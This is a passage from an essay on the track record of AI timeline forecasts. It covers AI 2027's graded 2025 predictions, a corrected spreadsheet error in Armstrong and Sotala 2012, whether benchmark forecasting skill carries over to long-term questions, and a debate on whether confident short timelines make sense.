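*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the measures its forecasters could check was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They had predicted a score of 85% on the same software-engineering test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but AI was helping with software research less than they had expected, partly because they had overestimated how much it was already helping when they wrote.

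They were grading their own work, and when they averaged the individual predictions instead of the categories, the 65% became 75%. A year's results can also mislead. The scenario has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In August 2026, Anthropic's central estimate of its speedup was just under 2 times, so this prediction may be close to schedule, although the two figures don't measure exactly the same thing.

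In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that step would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. This calculation lengthens both the wait before the step and the step itself, but slower progress in 2025 is evidence mainly about the wait. Returns to AI research after full automation could still be as high as the forecasters thought, or much lower.

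Some confident individuals did worse. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous math problems, in 2025. Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that one project would have AGI by the end of that year. Neither happened. McLau's miss alone is weak evidence of overconfidence, since a calibrated forecaster is wrong on about 40% of the predictions they give a 60% chance.

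### Older predictions and a spreadsheet error

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) covers 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. The dates differed so much, often by fifty years, that most of them had to be badly wrong. Fifteen had already failed by putting AI too early. That doesn't prove that people are usually too optimistic, because predictions of later dates, or of never, could not yet have failed in 2012.

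Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert *judgement*, as opposed to a model or some other argument, so Good, Schmidhuber and several others appeared in both groups. When Armstrong then divided the predictions by who had made them, 54% of those from people working on general AI put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers.

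The corrected figures suggest that people who work on general AI expect it sooner, which fits the gap between groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests two reasons why published forecasts lean early: optimists are more likely to become experts, and optimistic forecasts are more likely to be published. Sceptics have been overconfident too. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) concluded that experts tend to be overconfident after studying five well-known predictions about AI, including the hopes of the field's founders at the Dartmouth conference and Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of their successors.

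The spreadsheet error does not affect Armstrong and Sotala's other main point. Experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right, and neither condition holds for predicting AI. The conditions are even worse for predicting how long the step to superhuman AI will take, because forecasters can find out whether they were right only after human-level AI arrives.

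### Does a good record on benchmarks carry over?

Someone who predicted benchmark scores well has shown that she understands how quickly AI is improving at defined tasks, but she could still be as wrong as everyone else about how those tasks relate to the transition. Epoch AI points out that the research-engineering problems have quick, clear feedback and little of the mess of real research, so a good score doesn't mean that AI can take over AI research.

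Forecasting records support this doubt. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later made about equally accurate forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and views about long-term risks. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree about AGI. Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. He can expect benchmark scores to rise as quickly as Lifland does but think they are weaker evidence that AGI is close.

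The superforecasters' mistakes about benchmarks are a reason to expect human-level AI sooner than they estimated, but only a weak reason to expect faster improvement afterwards. Similarly, slow progress on a coding test in 2025 is a reason to expect human-level AI later than *AI 2027* forecasts, but it doesn't refute a one-year transition from human-level to superhuman AI.

### Confident about a short wait

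In 2025 two researchers, Tsvi and Abram, argued about whether anyone should be confident that very capable AI will arrive soon. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi reports that Abram put the chance of fast, unbounded, self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at about 50%. This estimate is more confident than an even chance sounds, because it puts half of the probability into about four years, and the outcome requires both that such an AI arrives in that time and that it improves quickly.

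Tsvi thought that people with short timelines were leaving out a step when they argued that AI will soon succeed at truly original tasks because it keeps succeeding at new kinds of task. He asked what justified extending the trend that far. He thought that a powerful mind needs many ideas about how to learn, and that evolution found these ideas through an enormous search but humans mostly don't have them.

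Abram first argued that successive language models had written like a schoolchild, then an undergraduate, then a graduate student, and that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around human level. Tsvi answered that it wouldn't be odd, because the models learn from text that humans wrote. Abram accepted that this defeated the argument as he had stated it, but pointed out that developers had since begun training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which removes the need for human examples.

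He also admitted that his view was unstable. He expected superintelligence in decades after talking to Tsvi, and in less than ten years after talking to Kokotajlo. If someone gives an event a 70% chance after talking to one friend and a 10% chance after talking to another, and has no reason to trust either friend more, his estimate should be about 40% regardless of which one he spoke to last.

Abram conceded in 2025 that language models failed when he asked them to prove new theorems, and that their mistakes were only getting harder to spot. AI has since produced many new proofs, so their earlier failure to do so no longer supports Tsvi's side. The rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' test fit Tsvi's doubts about originality better.

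An audience member compared Abram's case to whack-a-mole. Each time Tsvi named a weakness of language models, Abram suggested a way around it, but there could always be another weakness that nobody had thought of. Abram replied that developers can keep trying until they get past each one, and that AI might soon help them. That is a good reason to expect eventual success, but each attempt takes time, and his 50% estimate allowed only about four years for all of them.
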